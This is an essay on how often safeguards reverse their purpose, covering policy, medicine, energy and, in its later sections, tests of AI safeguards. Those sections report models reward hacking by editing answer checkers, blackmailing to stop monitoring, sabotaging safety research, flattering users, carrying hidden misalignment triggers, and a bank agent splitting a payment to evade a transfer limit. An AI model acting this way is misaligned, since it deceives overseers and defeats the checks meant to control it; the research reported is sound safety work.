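Air travel's record suggests that adding safeguards to a complex system doesn't usually make it more dangerous, but aviation is only one industry, and an unusually careful one. Estimating how often technologies and policies reverse their purpose requires evidence from many fields, including cases where nothing went wrong.

### Hirschman on the perverse effect

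The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988) that people allege reversals much more often than reversals occur. He studied three arguments against reform. The perversity thesis is that a reform will produce the opposite of what its supporters want, which amounts to a claim that the offset share is above 100%. The futility thesis is that the reform will change nothing, which amounts to a claim that the offset share is exactly 100%. The jeopardy thesis is about side effects, and claims that the reform will endanger some earlier achievement.

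Hirschman found the perversity thesis in every period he examined. In 1790, Edmund Burke predicted that the French Revolution's pursuit of equality and rights would end in oligarchy. Critics of the English Poor Laws said that relief created more poor people, and Charles Murray said much the same about American welfare in *Losing Ground* (1984).

An argument isn't wrong just because it is popular. Hirschman acknowledges that the French Revolution did lead to dictatorship. He also doesn't count reversals, so his claim that they are uncommon depends on general reasons and a few examples.

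One reason is that some policies leave people little room to react. Unemployment benefits might discourage some people from looking for work, but hardly anyone would blind themselves to qualify for a disability benefit. Where people do react, Hirschman thinks "some positive margin survives" typically. For example, he accepts that seat belts may make some drivers less careful, but considers it quite unlikely that they increase total fatal accidents. Later studies of seat-belt laws support him.

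Hirschman had also checked one alleged reversal. In 1936, Colombia passed a land reform that was supposed to turn tenants into owners. According to most local accounts, landowners responded by evicting their tenants, who became landless labourers. Hirschman went through the historical record for a book published in 1963 and concluded that critics had treated the law unfairly and that it had achieved several useful things.

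Mistakenly believing that a policy will backfire can also do damage. In 1834 the British Parliament made the workhouse the only form of public assistance, partly because critics had persuaded it that poor relief encouraged idleness. Workhouses separated families and made inmates wear special clothing. Hirschman thinks the results were so bad that they discredited the perversity thesis in Britain for decades.

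### Policies that allow no second try

Hirschman's last reason is that governments learn. If policymaking is "repetitive, incremental", officials can notice that a measure is backfiring and correct it before it does much harm.

This doesn't help when a government acts only once or makes a very large change all at once. A one-off measure may still be more likely to help than to harm, because people's reactions may be too weak to cancel the benefit. But if it backfires, nobody has earlier experience to learn from, and the harm may be done before anyone can respond.

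Suppose one policy in 20 reverses its purpose, and that a policy does 10 units of good if it works and 300 units of harm if it reverses. Adopting such a policy everywhere at once has an expected value of (0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 300), or −5.5 units. If the government first tries it in a hundredth of the country and expands it only if it works, a reversal does 3 units of harm instead of 300. The expected value is then about (0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 3), or 9.35 units. The frequency of reversal is the same in both cases, so knowing that reversals are rare isn't enough to show that a policy is worth adopting.

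Officials don't always learn from repeating a policy. Under the 10 a.m. rule, nearly every fire that American crews put out looked like a success, because any harm from the unburned vegetation came years later. Hirschman's argument holds only if the bad results arrive soon enough for officials to connect them with the policy.

### Forrester's case for pessimism

Jay Forrester, an engineer who pioneered computer simulations of social systems, took a much gloomier view in a 1971 article, "Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems". He argued that societies contain many feedback loops, in which an action changes conditions that influence later actions, and that people's minds are poorly equipped to predict how these loops interact. In his earlier model of a city, building cheap housing in a poor area made the area poorer because the housing attracted more people who needed work and took up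 land that employers could have used.

Hirschman called Forrester's article a good example of what the French call "intellectual terrorism", because Forrester told readers that only computer specialists could understand society. He also summarised it as claiming that any attempt to improve society makes matters worse. That seems unfair, since in the sentence Hirschman quotes, Forrester says only that programmes "at times" have the reverse of the desired result. Hirschman himself accepted that this happens now and then.

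Forrester's model, like Braess's road network, shows that reversals can happen but not how often they do. Complexity is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about a policy, including predictions that it will backfire. Even if nobody can foresee all the reactions to a policy, there is no general reason to expect them to outweigh its direct benefit.

### Airbags and gypsy moths

The computer scientist John McCarthy wanted critics of technology to compare harms with benefits. In his 1996 review of Tenner's book for Times Higher Education, he cited official figures showing that airbags had saved 1,500 lives in the United States and killed 22 infants. The deaths equaled about 1.5% of the lives saved. McCarthy regretted that Tenner had not made more such comparisons, although he acknowledged that the numbers are rarely available.

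Engineers were already redesigning airbags to prevent such deaths. McCarthy expected the redesign to cause harm too, but in the same proportion as the original airbags, which had caused 22 deaths and saved 1,500 lives. At that rate, preventing the 22 deaths would cause about a third of a death.

Airbags saved lives overall but may have had the opposite effect on infants. McCarthy didn't say how many of the 1,500 people saved were infants, but if fewer than 22 were, airbags killed more infants than they saved. The remedy would be to keep infants away from airbags, since getting rid of airbags would cause far more deaths.

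McCarthy also discussed the gypsy moth, which someone brought to the United States in the nineteenth century, hoping to start a silk industry. No industry followed, and the moth now damages forests. But people have moved many other species between continents, including horses, cattle and potatoes, often with great success. Judging from the moth alone would give a very misleading idea of how such introductions usually turn out.

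Like Tenner's clippings, lists of famous cases cannot show how often reversals happen, and they tend to leave out pleasant surprises. In *Indirectly doing harm*, the physician and sociologist Christakis (2009) gives the example of a heart drug. If it causes diarrhoea, everyone calls that a side effect, but if it also relieves the patient's indigestion, people often overlook it. To estimate how often reversals happen, researchers have to choose a type of intervention first and then count all the results they can find, good and bad.

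### Crime-prevention programmes

Criminologists have measured how often programmes meant to stop people from offending have the opposite effect. In *When crime prevention harms*, Welsh and Rocque (2014) examined 15 systematic reviews covering 574 studies and 645 separate results. They counted a result as harmful if people in the programme offended more than those in a comparison group and the difference was statistically significant.

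Of the 645 results, 22 (3.4%) were harmful, 232 (36%) showed less offending, and 391 (61%) showed no significant difference. A programme was therefore far more likely to have no measurable effect than to backfire, though the risk of backfiring varied a lot between types of programme.

| Type of programme | Studies | Studies with a harmful result |
|---|---|---|
| Scared Straight | 7 | 2 |
| Follow-up visits after domestic violence | 10 | 2 |
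| Boot camps | 32 | 5 |
| Drug courts | 154 | 5 |
| Mentoring | 20 | 0 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for offenders | 57 | 0 |

Scared Straight programmes take young offenders into prisons to frighten them away from crime. Two of the seven studies found harmful results, which is worrying, particularly since none found a significant benefit. The results for domestic violence are harder to interpret. If a visit from the police and a social worker makes victims more willing to report abuse, recorded offences could rise even though violence has not.

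Some of the 22 harmful results were probably due to chance. With the usual statistical test, about 2.5% of programmes that have no effect will appear significantly harmful. If 400 of the 645 results came from such programmes, about ten would look harmful by chance. Welsh and Rocque caution against treating one bad result as proof that a programme does harm. Ten of the 22 studies also reported neutral or good results for other outcomes.

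The count may also have missed some harmful programmes. A small study can fail to detect a real increase in offending, so some of the 391 results with no significant difference could come from programmes that did harm. Fifteen of the 22 studies that found harm were unpublished, and Welsh and Rocque knew of them only because the reviewers had searched dissertations and government reports. There could be other unpublished studies that the reviewers didn't find. The count leaves out the best-known harmful programme, the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, because none of the 15 reviews included it.

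The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study gave boys counselling and other help, and the criminologist Joan McCord found decades later that they had done worse than boys who got none. She suspected that programmes often backfire when they bring young offenders together, because the boys win each other's approval by misbehaving. All four of the harmful programmes for juveniles that Welsh and Rocque could classify worked with groups. But many successful programmes for juveniles also use groups, so this can't be the whole explanation.

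Welsh and Rocque looked only at programmes aimed at individuals. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024) examined 17 systematic reviews of measures aimed at places, such as extra policing in high-crime areas. It found that the large majority reduced crime, usually modestly or moderately, without pushing much of it into nearby areas. The rearranging effect, in which burglars move down the road, therefore seems to be uncommon or small.

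Thomson, Jepson and colleagues (2008) reported in *Assessing the unintended health impacts of road transport policies and interventions* that nine out of ten studies of new or improved roads found fewer accidents overall, although better roads tend to attract more traffic. The same review found that courses for convicted drivers and driving lessons in American-style high-school programmes were associated with more crashes. One plausible reason for the high-school result is that teenagers who take lessons at school get their licences sooner.

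### Medical practices that failed their trials

Doctors call it a "medical reversal" when a trial finds that an established practice is no better than an older or lesser one, such as a cheaper treatment or none at all. This is weaker than a reversal as defined here, because the practice may be useless without being harmful.

For *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) searched up to 15 years of issues of each journal and found 3,017 randomised trials of medical practices. They counted 396 medical reversals, which is 13% of all the trials and 24% of the 1,644 that tested established practices. The other 1,373 trials tested new practices, which could not qualify as reversals.

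The paper doesn't report how many of the 396 practices did harm, but it describes 20 examples in some detail. In four of these, patients did significantly worse on an outcome the practice was supposed to improve.

- Seven years after getting drug-releasing eye implants for inflammation, patients had poorer sight than patients who had taken ordinary drugs.
- Fewer cardiac-arrest patients left hospital with good brain function if paramedics used a chest-compression machine instead of their hands.
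- Patients whose surgeons operated on a beating heart were more likely to die within five years than those who had conventional bypass surgery. A larger trial found no such difference.
- Dieters who wore activity trackers lost 3.5 kg in two years, compared with 5.9 kg for those who recorded their own progress on a website.

Most of the other 16 practices were merely no better than the alternative. Stroke patients who wore tight stockings to prevent blood clots, for instance, got about as many clots as those who didn't. They had more adverse events, but these were side effects rather than a reversal of the stockings' purpose.

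If a fifth of all 396 practices were harmful in the same sense as those four, that would be about 80 practices, or 5% of the trials of established practices. This is a rough guess, because Herrera-Perez and colleagues chose the examples for variety rather than at random.

Even the 24% figure is weak evidence about medicine as a whole. Researchers are more likely to run a trial of a practice they doubt, and they would not withhold insulin from diabetics to test whether it works. Leading journals may also prefer surprising results. An earlier survey, *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013), covered ten years of a single journal. Of the 363 articles that tested standard care, 146 (40%) contradicted it and 138 supported it, according to HospiMedica's *Reversal of established medical practice common*. Because similar methods produced such different results, neither percentage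 can be a reliable estimate for all treatments.

Researchers may also fail to look for harm in trials. In *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective*, Howick, Koletsi and Ioannidis studied treatments covered by Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of medical trials. Only 5.6% of the 1,567 treatments had high-quality evidence of a benefit, and harms were recorded for only 36.8%, according to Links Medicus' *We don’t know whether most medical treatments work* (2022). The other treatments may still work, but without high-quality evidence nobody can say how many of them do more harm than good.

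### Energy rebound

In energy economics, the rebound effect is the share of expected savings lost because people respond to greater efficiency by using more energy. If a new boiler should save a household 100 units of gas but saves only 70 because the family keeps the house warmer, the rebound is 30%. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons predicted that greater efficiency would increase energy use, which would mean a rebound above 100%.

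The family's warmer house is a direct rebound. The effect can also spread through the economy, because people spend the money they save on other things that take energy to make, and cheaper energy helps industries grow. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviews 33 estimates meant to include these wider effects.

Twenty-one of these come from models that simulate how prices, wages and production adjust across an economy. The average rebound was 58%. Only one of the 21 had a main estimate above 100% for a whole economy, and two others had such estimates for individual industries.

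Scotland was the exception, with a rebound of just over 130%. It sells a lot of electricity to England and Wales, so when its producers become more efficient, they can sell more. In a similar model of the whole United Kingdom, which exports little electricity, the rebound was only about 30%. Whether the same improvement counts as having backfired can therefore depend on whether the analysis covers Scotland or the whole United Kingdom.

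The other 12 estimates use different methods. Three were above 100%. The first was 102% for the United States, which is too close to 100% to tell whether energy use rose or fell as a result. The second averaged 150% across 40 regions, but its results for individual countries ranged from −2,716% to 636%, which Brockway and colleagues consider rather implausible. The third was 208% for China, but another method in the same study gave 77%.

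Four of the 33 estimates, or about 12%, were above 100% for at least one whole economy. This is a share of estimates, several of which cover the same country, so it doesn't show that 12% of efficiency improvements backfire. Many of the results also change greatly with assumptions that are hard to check, such as how easily firms can replace labour or machinery with energy. The evidence that efficiency improvements lose much of their expected energy savings is much better than the evidence that they increase energy use.

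*The Rebound Effect in Road Transport*, an OECD working paper, combined 1,138 estimates from 76 studies. On average, drivers of more efficient cars offset about 12% of the fuel savings in the short run by driving more, and about 32% in the long run. The effect probably grows because people need time to change where they live and work. These figures exclude any wider effects on the economy.

Whether a rebound counts as a reversal also depends on the policy's purpose. Brockway and colleagues describe a model of Scandinavian households in which greater efficiency reduced energy use, with a rebound of about 40%, but increased carbon emissions. The households' electricity was already low in carbon, so using less of it prevented few emissions, and they spent the money they saved on things that caused more emissions. A policy with this result would be a partial success for a government that wanted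 to save energy and a reversal for one that wanted to slow climate change.

### The cases compared

These counts differ too much to average, but in all of them erosion and failure appear more common than reversal. The earlier cases look similar when compared.

| Technology | Offset share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics, all uses | Probably well below 50% | Modelled |
| Antibiotics for bacteria in the urine without symptoms | Above 100% | Measured in a randomised trial |
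| American levees, through extra building | At most about 13% | Building measured, damage modelled |
| American levees, through water pushed onto neighbours | About 73% of the gain in home values | Measured from house sales |
| Fire suppression in dry forests | Unknown, possibly above 100% | Burning measured, effect of firefighting uncertain |
| Seat-belt laws | From 0% to about 60% | Deaths measured, change in belt use assumed |
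| Antilock brakes on Munich taxis | About 100% | Crashes measured in a randomised trial, benefit predicted |
| Airbags | About 1.5% | Deaths counted, lives saved modelled |

Most of these technologies are known partly for their revenge effects, so they should look worse than a random selection would. Even so, only antibiotics have a measured offset share clearly above 100%, and only for a narrow use that doctors could stop while keeping the others. Fire suppression is the most serious candidate for a large-scale reversal.

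The measurements are also most reliable for the narrowest questions. Researchers can randomly assign different brakes to taxis, but they can't observe a world in which nobody discovered penicillin. The figures for entire technologies therefore rely on models, which leaves more room for the true effects to be worse than estimated.

### When reversal is more likely

Many of the clearest reversals occurred because the measure could do little good. Women with bacteria in their urine but no symptoms didn't need treatment, and the 737 MAX rarely flew at the steep angles for which Boeing designed MCAS. When a problem is very rare or mild, even a small harm can outweigh the benefit of addressing it. When the problem is serious, these cases suggest that three conditions make a reversal more likely.

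Some technologies and policies act on targets that adapt. Bacteria and insects evolve, thieves change their methods, and AI systems might learn to evade a safeguard. As with pesticides, adaptation alone usually does no more than cancel the benefit, and people end up worse off only if something else changes too.

Slow feedback allows a harmful policy to continue and spread, although it doesn't cause the harm itself. The policy's benefits appear at once, and the harm comes later. A two-year trial was long enough to show that activity trackers didn't help dieters, but foresters had to wait decades to see what happened to forests without small fires.

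The third condition is growing exposure, in which people put more lives or property at risk because they trust the protection, as when they build behind levees. This can produce a reversal even if the protection works as designed.

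## What tests of AI safeguards have found

Researchers can run the same AI model with and without a safeguard, which they can't do with a town and its levee. This removes much of the doubt about what would have happened without the safeguard. Most of the tests from 2025 and 2026 involve language models, which write text and can also operate software. The safeguards include a sentence in the model's instructions, changes to its training, and programs that check its actions.

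The expected benefit is harder to pin down. If developers want a safeguard to eliminate a particular failure, then

offset share = failure rate with the safeguard ÷ failure rate without it

A safeguard that removes nine in ten failures scores 10%, so a high score may only mean that the safeguard was weak.

### Instructions that backfire

The easiest safeguard to add is an extra instruction in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. In *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence*, Aydin (2025) tested instructions based on the motto "think first, verify always" on seven models. Some prompts contained a false claim, for example that someone had found a way to reverse SHA-256, a standard one-way hash function. Aydin counted how often the models' answers echoed the claim.

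GPT-4.1 nano echoed false claims 56.7% of the time without the extra instruction and 78.7% of the time with it, so the rate rose to 139% of its original level. It rose to between 115% and 142% of its original level in four other models, and to 235% in one from the French company Mistral. The paper gives two different pairs of raw rates for the Mistral model, but the rate more than doubles in both. Only Google's Gemma was unaffected.

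The count may exaggerate the harm, because a model told to check a claim is more likely to mention it. If the count included answers that mentioned the claim in order to reject it, some careful answers would have been counted as failures.

A similar instruction told the model to say what it really was. It almost eliminated another problem, in which a model takes on a false identity or false credentials at a user's request. The offset share was 10% or less for all seven models. Aydin suggests that narrow, concrete instructions like this one tend to work better than ones that conflict with the rest of the prompt.

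Aydin's main results cover nine tests on each of seven models, for 63 combinations. The instructions reduced the failure in 42, made no difference in four and increased it in 17 (27%), although four of those increases were 7% or less. Welsh and Rocque found a much lower rate for crime-prevention programmes, but they counted only statistically significant harm, so the two rates aren't comparable. A bad instruction is also much easier to correct than a bad crime programme, because a developer can test it on its own model and delete it the same day.

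*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports a reversal that depended on language. In each simulation, ten copies of a model played people in a closed facility, where an authority figure increasingly pressured them to accept sexual coercion. Some copies had instructions to refuse harmful demands and protect the vulnerable. Fukui scored each group on an index that rises with private thoughts and sexual content and falls when characters speak up to protect someone.

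When all ten copies had the instructions instead of none, the index fell from 1.27 to −1.22 in English but rose from −0.52 to 1.00 in Japanese. That was an improvement of 1.84 standard deviations in English and a deterioration of 0.77 in Japanese. If the instructions should have helped as much in Japanese as in English, the offset share was 1 − (−0.77 ÷ 1.84), or about 142%.

Fukui's explanation is that about 89% of the protective remarks in Japanese were general appeals to group harmony, compared with 41% in English. Such appeals tell everyone to support each other, which does little to stop the person causing the harm.

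It isn't clear, however, that the Japanese groups behaved worse. The index counts private thoughts as a sign of trouble, but some of them may have been silent objections, since 69% of the private thoughts in the fully instructed Japanese groups came when sexual themes first appeared. The instructions helped on a simpler measure, the refusal rate when the authority figure demanded silence near the end. In Japanese, that rate was 74% with the instructions and 52% without them.

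Fukui had not predicted the reversal. In later tests on three families of models, the instructions helped all three in English, but only Meta's Llama showed the reversal in Japanese. The result is a good reason to test safeguards in every language people will use, but it is weak evidence that safety instructions generally backfire outside English.

### Cheating with and without permission

Developers improve many models through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes the model learns to raise its score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model that writes programs might make a program exit before the tests can fail.

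In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that when models learned to earn rewards through unintended shortcuts, known as reward hacking, they also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging safety research. This spread from a narrow fault to general misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment. Telling the models during training that the shortcuts were acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour.

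In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results with a public model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so it could earn a high score by cheating. They then put it in scenarios where it could misbehave, for instance by blackmailing someone to stop a company from installing a system to monitor the model. Permission to cheat removed nearly all the additional misalignment. The model still cheated on the programming problems, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

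A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats against its developers' wishes is also learning to defy them, while a model with permission is doing as it was told. If so, forbidding a shortcut that the scoring still rewards could backfire, because each successful cheat would also be an act of disobedience. Jose and Stastny show that permission works better than no permission, but not that a ban works worse than saying nothing. They also note that a replication by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from permission in the models it tested.

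Researchers also tried giving a model advance permission to reward hack, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model then produced favourable descriptions of reward hacking, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 over four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for the others.

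That is a clear reversal, with an offset share above 100%. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened a link between cheating and misbehaviour that the model had already learned from ordinary text. A larger or better-designed set of documents might work.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, tested a ban on cheating. Their models solved arithmetic puzzles but could also cheat by editing the file that checked the answer. Before reinforcement learning, the models trained on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. That was enough to make one model, Qwen2.5-7B, cheat about 96% of the time by the end of reinforcement learning. The researchers then tried several safeguards on it.

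| Safeguard | Cheating | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 96% | Very few |
| Strict ban in the prompt | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Milder ban in the prompt | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Lower score for cheating | Below 20% | Recovered and kept rising |
| Removing the cheating examples first | Near zero | About 78% |

Under the strict ban, the model stopped cheating but solved nothing. The milder ban was much better than no safeguard, because the unprotected model had almost entirely stopped producing honest solutions. Removing the reward for cheating or the examples that taught it worked best. Lowering the score for cheating also helped on programming tests outside the training, where the largest penalty cut the cheating rate from 38% to 15% on one test and from 14% to 3% on another. The experiment measured only cheating, so it can't show whether the bans caused wider misbehaviour.

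Training a model against a monitor can also teach the model to hide its cheating instead of stopping, according to earlier work that Khalifa and colleagues review.

### Writing about misaligned AI

Language models learn from published text, including a lot of writing about how AI might go wrong. If training on that writing makes models more likely to misbehave, warnings about AI could have a revenge effect.

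Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a model from scratch on different texts. The model was small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each test question described a situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. Only some of the situations also appeared in the added texts.

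| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations in the added texts | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Texts about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Texts about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added texts about misaligned AI raised the rate of misaligned choices by six points in the situations they described and had no effect in other situations. They made up about 1% of the training text, with an average of nearly 2,800 documents for each situation, so a few more warnings on the internet would presumably have a much smaller effect.

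Removing most discussion of AI made a bigger difference, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. But the filter removed news and science fiction as well as safety researchers' warnings, so the result doesn't show how much of the harm came from the warnings.

The six-point increase also disappeared after post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The model with the added misalignment texts then made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one, possibly because the bad behaviour had become easier for later training to target. But Tice and colleagues found other ways of adding the texts that produced a lasting increase. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a related finding that training models on documents stating that language models reward hack made them reward hack more often.

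None of these experiments measures the warnings' main benefit, that developers may act on them, so the offset share is unknown. But people can reduce the harm and still publish warnings. Adding texts about well-behaved AI to the training data worked better than removing discussion of AI, and much of the advantage survived post-training. When the post-trained models were prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on those texts made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

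### Repairs that standard tests miss

Good behaviour learned from documents can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) taught models to assign trading ships according to a fictional charter of fair principles, even when another ship was cheaper. They trained one model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the ship chosen under the charter was also the cheapest.

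When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. In another run, the researchers replaced 164 of the practice examples (2%) with ones that put profit ahead of the charter, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. If the model would never have followed the charter without the documents, the replacement examples cancelled about 86% of the documents' benefit (1 − 13 ÷ 90).

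This is erosion, but not much of a revenge effect, because the documents didn't cause the damage. More worryingly, both versions of the model described and endorsed the charter about equally in conversation, so a developer who only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a similar problem with fixes for emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code often give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. One proposed fix is to mix good examples into the training data. GPT-4o trained on mixtures containing up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time.

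The researchers then asked for answers in the form of Python code, which resembled the bad training examples. For models trained on 20% insecure code, the share of misaligned answers rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on a set of recipes in which the fish recipes, 20% of the total, were poisonous. It gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

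Further training on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour didn't remove the problem either. Permission to misbehave, which worked well for Jose and Stastny, also left hidden triggers. A prompt similar in form to the permission could set off misalignment even if it meant the opposite. The effect was weaker when the model trained on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning, as often happens in reinforcement learning.

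Dubiński and colleagues report that the repairs also reduced misbehaviour on prompts with triggers, so a repaired model is still safer than an unrepaired one. But a developer may overestimate the improvement and give the model work they would not otherwise have trusted it with.

### Checking what agents do

An AI agent is a model that takes actions, such as sending emails or moving files. Developers can add a guardrail, a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails that predict an action's consequences and block the action if the consequences look dangerous. The study compared four models with and without a guardrail on office-style computer work and simulated household chores.

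| Model | Safety score, computer work | Task completion score, computer work | Chores completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

On computer work, the guardrail made every model safer, and the largest fall in task completion was 8.4 points. That fall is a side effect if the guardrail is meant to prevent unsafe actions. If the goal is to get more work done safely, the chores are a better test. Gemini safely completed many more chores with the guardrail, but GLM completed fewer, which is a reversal of that goal. The other two models safely completed slightly fewer.

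The guardrails also used a lot of computing power. Agents with guardrails processed about six times as many tokens as agents without them on computer work, and three times as many on chores. When the guardrail only offered advice that the agent could ignore, two of the four models became slightly less safe on computer work.

To test whether the predictions themselves were helping, Zhao and colleagues corrupted them. With inverted predictions, Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, but its completion score fell to 13.7. An agent that does so little has few chances to break rules. Irrelevant predictions also gave a higher safety score than genuine ones, but lowered task completion by about ten points. Some of the ordinary guardrail's benefit may therefore come from interrupting the agent rather than correctly predicting danger.

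Training a model to refuse bad requests in conversation may not be enough once it can act. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) told two models working in a simulated bank not to transfer more than $1,000 at a time and not to split a payment to get around the limit. Llama 3.1 never recommended breaking these rules when it lacked access to the transfer tool, but with access it broke them or tried to in 12 to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was worded.

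For requests that required some arithmetic, Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of cases when software was in place to block them, and completed them in 41% of cases when it wasn't. These figures come from separate set-ups, so they don't mean the block stopped only half the attempts. The block intercepted forbidden transfers as intended, but the experiment shows how much the bank would depend on it. In one case without the block, the model split $2,000 into two payments of $1,000, which a filter that checked only the size of each payment would miss.

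### Flattery from approval training

Developers also train models by having people compare answers and favouring the kind they prefer. This is meant to make models more helpful, but people like being told they are right, so the training can also favour answers that agree with a user who is wrong.

Suppose a model answers correctly in 60 out of 100 conversations, and approval training would raise that to 75 if users never expressed an opinion. In 20 of the conversations, the user states a mistaken view. If the trained model always agrees, it loses the 15 correct answers it would have given in those conversations and falls back to 60, which cancels the whole gain (an offset share of 100%). If it agrees half the time, it averages 67.5 correct answers, and the offset share is 50%. Approval training could make answers less accurate overall if enough users state mistaken views.

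In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, agree with users excessively. Fukui cites the episode as a publicly visible case of approval training favouring agreement over accuracy. OpenAI quickly withdrew the update, and could do so without abandoning approval training, which has also made models much more useful. The episode doesn't show what share of approval training's overall benefit such effects offset.

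### Reversals, erosion and successes

| Safeguard | Offset share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to verify, against false claims | 100–235% | Reversal in six of seven models |
| Safety instructions in Japanese | About 142%, if they should have helped as much as in English | Reversal on one index, in one family of models |
| Documents excusing reward hacking | Above 100% | Reversal |
| Charter taught through documents, then 2% contrary examples | About 86% | Erosion |
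| Good examples mixed with insecure code | Near 0% on standard questions, higher on code-like prompts | Hidden erosion |
| Guardrails that predict consequences | Unknown | Mixed |
| Permission to reward hack | Near 0% | Success, though one replication found no benefit |
| Removing cheating examples from training | Near 0% | Success |
| Instruction against false identities | 0–10% | Success |

The proportion of reversals here says little about how often AI safeguards backfire, for the same reasons as with the medical trials.

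Tests on small models can also miss both the benefits and the harms of a safeguard. Baines and colleagues found that training on documents about the charter affected the behaviour of larger models but not that of a model with 4 billion parameters, however many documents it trained on. A safeguard that fails in a small model might therefore work in a large one. Khalifa and colleagues found that cheating developed much less in some of the smaller models they tested than in the larger ones, and a large model might find ways around a safeguard that a small model could not.

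Artificial tasks leave out much of what happens when people use AI. A model that picks the safer of two written options might not make the same choice during a long job with real tools, and a capable model might recognise a test and behave unusually well. The experiments were also too short to show whether people come to rely more on AI because they trust its safeguards, much as people build more on land protected by a levee.

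## Whether past reversals justify pessimism about AI safeguards

Pessimists about AI safeguards draw on test results, the history of other technologies, and general arguments about how safeguards work. Some think safeguards barely change the danger. Others accept that safeguards reduce everyday harm but expect them to make the worst case worse, as levees can. The most pessimistic think safeguards raise total risk, which would be a reversal.

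People who claim that safeguards achieve little sometimes argue that making AI safe is impossible. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of objections to worrying about AI, describes publications arguing that nobody can solve basic parts of the problem, such as containing an advanced AI or verifying its behaviour. Some people conclude that safety research is wasted effort, but a safeguard that stops nine failures in ten prevents most of the harm even though it guarantees nothing. Several safeguards in recent tests stopped at least that share of the failures they targeted, so the claim that safeguards achieve little is too sweeping for today's models. It could still be true of systems much more capable than the people overseeing them.

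### Frequency and severity

The simplest argument for pessimism is that technologies and policies sometimes backfire, so AI safeguards will too. A developer can calculate how much to worry about this, as the following invented numbers illustrate.

Suppose 5% of safeguards backfire, a little more than the share of harmful results among crime-prevention programmes. A developer tests a new safeguard and gets a worrying result, which is four times as likely if the safeguard will backfire as if it won't. The odds of backfiring were 1 to 19 before the test. They are now four times higher, at 4 to 19, which is a probability of 4 ÷ 23, or about 17%.

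Suppose also that a safeguard cuts harm by 60% if it works and raises it by 50% if it backfires. If *p* is the probability of backfiring, the safeguard is worth having when

60 × (1 − *p*) > 50 × *p*

This is true as long as *p* is below 60 ÷ 110, or about 55%. At 17%, the developer should go ahead. But if backfiring would raise harm by 600%, to seven times its original level, the threshold falls to 60 ÷ 660, or about 9%.

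| Chance of backfiring | Expected harm if backfiring adds 50% | Expected harm if backfiring adds 600% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Falls by 55% | Falls by 27% |
| 17% | Falls by 41% | Rises by 55% |

The severity of reversals matters as much as their frequency. Safeguards that do nothing also matter, although they cause no harm themselves. If half of all safeguards had no effect, 45% worked and 5% backfired severely, the successes might cut expected harm by 27% while the reversals raised it by 30%. Safeguards would then increase harm slightly on average, even though successes outnumbered reversals nine to one.

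The weak point of the argument is the 5% figure. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI risk has no useful reference class, or set of similar past events from which to calculate a frequency. Car insurers have data on past accidents, and poker players have a precise model of the game, but AI forecasters have only personal judgment, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

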